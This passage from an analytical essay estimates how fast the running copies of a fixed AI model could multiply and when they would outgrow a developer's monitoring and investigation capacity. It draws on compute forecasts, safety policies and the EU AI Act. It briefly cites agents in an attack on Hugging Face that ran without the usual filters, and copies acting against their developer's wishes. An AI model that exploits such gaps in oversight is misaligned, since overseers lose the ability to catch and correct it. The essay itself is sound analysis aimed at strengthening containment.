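The number of copies can also grow because each one becomes cheaper to run. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) compares GPT-3.5, which cost $20 per million tokens in late 2022, with a model that was faster, scored better on a broad test of knowledge and cost about $0.04. That is a 500-fold drop in less than three years, or about tenfold a year. However, the cheaper model is a different one, with 8 billion weights instead of 175 billion. For an unchanged model, only better serving software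 adds to the growth, since the count of H100-equivalents already includes better chips.

A company can also move computing power from training models to running them. But OpenAI already used about half of its computing power to run models in 2025, so stopping all its research and training would have only about doubled the number of copies it could run.

A model can take over ten times as many of its company's chips only if it starts with less than a tenth of them. The tenfold step in the example therefore fits a new internal model much better than ChatGPT, because a flagship product that already uses half the chips can't grow that much. Dean expected a leading company to run its AI researchers on about 6% of its computing power at the end of 2027. Ten times as many AI researchers would need 60%, which is a lot but not impossible. This limit on growth isn't reassuring, because most of the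 agents in the July attack on Hugging Face ran on an internal model without the usual filters.

Such a shift could happen very fast. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a paper mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, estimates that a company could run about 20 times as many AI researchers within hours if it gave them priority over its other work, or within weeks if it had to install new chips. For comparison, the paper cites an estimate that keeping up progress in computer chips now takes about 18 times as many human researchers as in the 1970s, an increase that took roughly half a century.

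Finally, once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can run the model, and the number of copies no longer depends on the developer's chips or decisions. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. It names running open-weight models as one likely use of the rest, and says that demand for such models may be surging. A developer that publishes its weights can no longer slow this growth or measure it.

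### The projections of tenfold and 25-fold growth

Genewein and colleagues consider a case close to an unchanged model, in which AI reaches human level and the underlying model then stops improving, but *effective compute* keeps growing tenfold a year. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. A company that could run 1,000 copies at first could run 10,000 after one year and 100 million after five, or 1 million copies a hundred times as fast. Starting from a single copy, reaching 100 million would take eight years.

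The tenfold rate is the product of three factors:

- 1.5 for the computing power that a dollar buys
- 2.5 for the money that companies spend on it
- 3 for more efficient algorithms

This comes to 11.25, which they round down. They say the true rate may be higher and may be accelerating. But the factor of 3 comes from studies of how much computing power people need to train a model to a given standard. It doesn't help anyone run more copies of a model that has already been trained. Without that factor, the growth rate is 3.75-fold a year, and 1,000 copies take almost nine years to become 100 million. That rate is close to the fourfold yearly growth in OpenAI's computing power.

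MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the "AI population" could grow faster, by about 25-fold a year at a fixed skill level. They multiply the tenfold yearly gain in running efficiency by 2.5-fold yearly growth in inference compute. By comparison, total human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. They consider 25-fold conservative because a company could use the same gains to run smarter models, and would do so if that got more done.

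They support the tenfold gain in efficiency with a theoretical argument that each doubling of effective training compute roughly halves the cost of running a model of a given skill. But according to a footnote to the same sentence, doubling the running efficiency takes four times the effective training compute. If the footnote is right, tenfold growth in effective training compute makes running a model only about 3.2 times cheaper each year, and the population grows about eightfold. The observed fall in prices still supports the tenfold efficiency gain, but prices can also fall because sellers accept smaller profits.

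These rates give very different dates for a hundredfold rise:

| What grows | Growth per year | Years to 100 times | Years left after an immediate tenfold shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's spending on computing power, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | 2.2-fold | 5.8 | 2.9 |
| World's AI computing power, 2025 | 3-fold | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| OpenAI's computing power, 2024 and 2025 | 4-fold | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| ChatGPT's daily messages, year to June 2025 | 5.8-fold | 2.6 | 1.3 |
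| MacAskill and Moorhouse's AI population, at a fixed skill | 25-fold | 1.4 | 0.7 |

For a truly unchanged model, the rows for computing power are the most relevant, and the last row isn't relevant at all.

### Counting only the copies with access

The table treats every copy alike, but the formula should use only the number of copies that have the access in question, such as passwords and network connections. That number can rise without any new chips.

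OpenAI was probably running around 2 million copies at any moment in 2025, most of them answering ChatGPT users. Anthropic reported about 30,000 agents on its main internal platform in August 2026. The first number is about 70 times the second, though the comparison is rough because the figures come from different companies a year apart. A company could get most of the way to a hundredfold rise in agents by turning most of its existing chatbot copies into agents with access to its customers' systems.

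Agent use also seems to be growing faster than computing power. At OpenAI, the ratio of agents' working hours to researchers' working hours roughly tripled between June and mid-August 2026. At that pace, it would grow a hundredfold in less than a year. The pace almost certainly won't last, because a company that has just started using agents is growing from a small base. But the number of agents with access could still grow faster than the supply of chips.

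### Why growth may slow down

Chips and electricity are already scarce. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30% that year. OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023 and 1.9 at the end of 2025, and the company expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, growth in power slows from about threefold a year to 2.5-fold.

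The largest developers also can't grow faster than everyone else indefinitely. In Epoch AI's illustration, the top two start with 20% of the world's AI computing power and quadruple theirs every year, while the world's total triples. Their share doubles within two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, they can hardly grow faster than the total. Fourfold growth could continue only if the industry more than doubled its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically.

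On these figures, the number of copies could still rise a hundredfold, which would take 3.3 years at fourfold annual growth. A thousandfold rise would take five years and use up most of the room for growth. The number of copies would not reach a containment limit a million times the present number for a very long time, unless better software greatly reduces the compute each copy needs.

The number of copies can grow less if a model already uses many chips. Suppose a flagship runs on half of OpenAI's chips, or 5% to 7.5% of the world's. If it took over every AI chip on Earth, it could run only 13 to 20 times as many copies at the same speed. A hundredfold rise would also require the world's stock to grow for one and a half to two years at threefold a year, and the flagship would still need all of it. That won't happen, so the worked example is realistic only for models that start small, or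 for the copies of a model that have a particular kind of access.

Dean expected the number of AI chips to grow about 1.65-fold a year through 2027, limited by the supply of very fast memory and by the advanced packaging that joins memory to processors. He expected the supply of silicon wafers to slow growth to about 1.25-fold a year after that. If chips keep getting 1.35 times as efficient each year, the computing power that factories produce would grow about 1.7-fold a year after 2027, and a hundredfold rise would take almost nine years. His forecast deserves some weight because in April 2025 he put the world's total at the end of that year at 18 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI later estimated that manufacturers had sold about 20 million.

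Customers may also be slow to use the capacity that the chips provide. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that even human-level AI might be a "normal technology", with effects no larger than the internet's and a pace that lets societies adapt. Firms have good reasons to move slowly. Their staff have to redesign jobs, find tasks for agents and check the results, and a bank takes a bigger risk by giving agents access to its payment system than a person does by asking for a recipe.

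The available figures suggest that growth has been fast so far, at least for the leading developers. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI says this pace is almost certainly unsustainable, since it would mean about 80-fold growth in a year. Revenue is also an imperfect guide to the number of copies, because a company can earn more from the same number by charging more for a better model. But most of the recent demand is for programming and other agent work, where each customer needs many more tokens and often gives the copies real access.

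If slow adoption by customers leaves chips idle, the developer can use them to run its own agents. AI companies adopt agents faster than almost anyone, and their agents work close to the weights, the monitoring software and the next model's training. Slow adoption elsewhere therefore limits the total number of copies without limiting the number inside the developer, where a containment failure could do the most damage.

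A stronger reason to doubt the claim is that a closed model doesn't stay in use long enough. OpenAI was selling GPT-5 in the autumn of 2025, GPT-5.5 by May 2026 and GPT-5.6 by July. If the number of copies grows fourfold a year, it only doubles in six months. A model that its developer replaces after half a year will come nowhere near a hundred times its initial number of copies, not counting the jump in its first weeks as customers switch to it.

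For closed models, growth alone probably won't make one fixed set of weights uncontainable, because developers keep replacing the weights. But the customers, their tools and their passwords carry over to the next model. Each successor therefore starts with roughly as many copies as its predecessor had at the end, and the number keeps rising from there. The successor is also usually more skilled, so its containment limit is probably lower.

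Published weights stay fixed, but most users of an open-weight model move to a better one when it appears, and chips running the old model can't run the new one at the same time. An old open-weight model would probably have many running copies only if it did something that newer models refuse to do.

### When the guards grow too

All the dates so far assume that the limit stays where it is. If the capacity to contain grows by a factor *h* every year, the limit grows with it, and the time becomes

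*t* = ln(*K*/*N*) / (ln(*g*) − ln(*h*))

Only the difference between the growth rates counts. If copies multiply fourfold a year and the guards' capacity doubles, the result is the same as if copies doubled and the guards' capacity stayed fixed. With a limit 100 times the present number and copies multiplying fourfold:

| Yearly growth in the capacity to contain | Years until the copies reach the limit |
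|---|---|
| None | 3.3 |
| 5% | 3.4 |
| 2-fold | 6.6 |
| 3-fold | 16 |
| 4-fold or more | never |

Human research effort worldwide grows by at most about 5 per cent a year, and growth at that rate gives the guards about six more weeks. A single company can grow its effort much faster for a few years by hiring people from elsewhere. But only about 10,000 people work at the leading AI developers, by Epoch AI's rough count, and very few of them investigate misbehaving agents.

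AI monitoring can grow as fast as deployment, but human review doesn't grow automatically. Suppose monitors settle 90% of cases themselves and pass the rest to people. The same investigators can then cover ten times as many copies, but if the number of copies quadruples every year, they will be as busy as before after 1.7 years. To keep up indefinitely, the monitors have to pass on a smaller share of cases every year. If the number of investigators doubles every year while the number of copies quadruples, that share has to halve every year, with no loss of accuracy on the cases that nobody will look at again.

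The same is true of any one-off improvement. Making a model misbehave a tenth as often, or adding a filter that removes nine cases in ten, exactly offsets a tenfold shift of computing power. That trade is worthwhile if the developer can make another improvement of the same size every 20 months. Anthropic's strongest safeguards achieved at least a tenfold improvement for its browser agents in 2026, but it is unclear how many times anyone can repeat that.

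Public authorities have a harder problem, because their speed hardly changes. The European Commission proposed the EU's main AI law in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. At fourfold yearly growth, deployment would increase more than 90-fold in that time. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest imagining that technology advances as fast as it did over the past century while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They recall that Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations over the Cuban missile crisis, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier. At ten times the speed, the whole crisis would have lasted 31 hours.

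Steady growth at least gives a developer some warning. If every copy produces cases at the same rate, a developer whose staff are busy half the time knows that it has reached half its limit. If the number of copies grows fourfold a year, it has six months left to hire, improve its monitors or stop adding copies. Genewein and colleagues list deliberate slowdowns after accidents among the things that could hold AI back, though they think competition between companies and between countries may override them. OpenAI's pause in September shows that a company will sometimes stop temporarily despite that competition.

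Sudden growth gives no such warning. If a company at 20% of its limit multiplies the copies of an internal model tenfold over a weekend, it will be at twice its limit on Monday. It may not notice for some time, because the staff who would notice are busy with the backlog. This seems to be the most plausible way for growth in deployment to overwhelm the guards of an unchanged model. It is also the easiest to prevent, because the company can add copies in smaller steps.

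### What a safety test at launch misses

A safety test before release measures what a model can do and, less precisely, how often it misbehaves. The number of copies, their speed, their access and the number of people watching them can all change the day after the test without affecting the model's scores.

Even a very good test provides less assurance as deployment grows. A clean result that rules out more than one event a day at launch would allow up to 100 a day after use grows a hundredfold. Staff who can investigate 20 cases a day could easily keep up at launch but might then fall far behind, even though the model hadn't changed and the test contained no mistakes.

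AI companies mostly don't plan for an unchanged model becoming uncontainable as its deployment grows. The safety policies that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published set their main thresholds by capability, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack. A model that stays below a threshold needs fewer safeguards than one that crosses it, whether the company runs a thousand copies or a hundred million.

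Capability is a sensible starting point for setting safeguards, because developers can test it before release and a threshold based only on the number of copies would include any popular translation tool. But a model just below the capability threshold, which fails at a dangerous task 999 times in 1,000, gets lighter safeguards no matter how many copies are running.

European law takes number into account, at least on paper. The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, meaning roughly the risk of large-scale harm across the EU. A model falls into this category if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes when its training took more than 10²⁵ operations in total. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI's chips for running models performed about 10²⁵ operations every day in 2025. The threshold doesn't count the computing power used to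 run a model after training.

The Commission can also put a model in the category by its own decision, with the criteria in the EU AI Act's *Annex XIII*. Some of these concern the model's deployment as much as its skill:

- its level of autonomy and scalability, and the tools it has access to
- its reach, which the law presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU can use it
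- the number of registered end-users

Recital 111 of the EU AI Act provides for an overall assessment of the criteria for designating a model. The European Commission's guidance on AI agents says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. So the Commission could, in principle, designate a model of modest skill because very many people give it extensive access. This would be close to the policy that follows from treating the number of running copies as a factor in containment.

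*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Commission could measure reach. The study was written for the Commission's research centre and doesn't necessarily reflect the Commission's views. One of its examples is a slight bias in one model, which matters little if a few people use the model and a lot if it influences decisions all over Europe. This argument also depends on numbers, but it concerns harm that builds up through ordinary use, whereas containment concerns copies that act against their developer's wishes.

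For containment, the number of running copies matters more than the number of business users, which Annex XIII uses to measure a model's reach. A company that runs a million agents counts as one business user, while 10,000 small firms that each ask a chatbot one question a week count as 10,000. A model used only inside the company that developed it, like the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, has no registered users. The threshold also misses later growth, because a popular model passes 10,000 business users early on and there is no higher threshold for a hundredfold rise after that. The criterion closest to the number of copies is "scalability", which the Act doesn't define.

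Developers could fill part of this gap without any new law by stating how much deployment a test result covers, for instance up to 50 million runs a day with a specified list of permissions and number of staff on call. They would then have to test again when they went outside any of these limits, as well as when they changed the weights. If they left a tenfold margin at launch and use grew fourfold a year, the result would stay valid for about 20 months. If they moved more chips to the model, they might use up the margin in a week.
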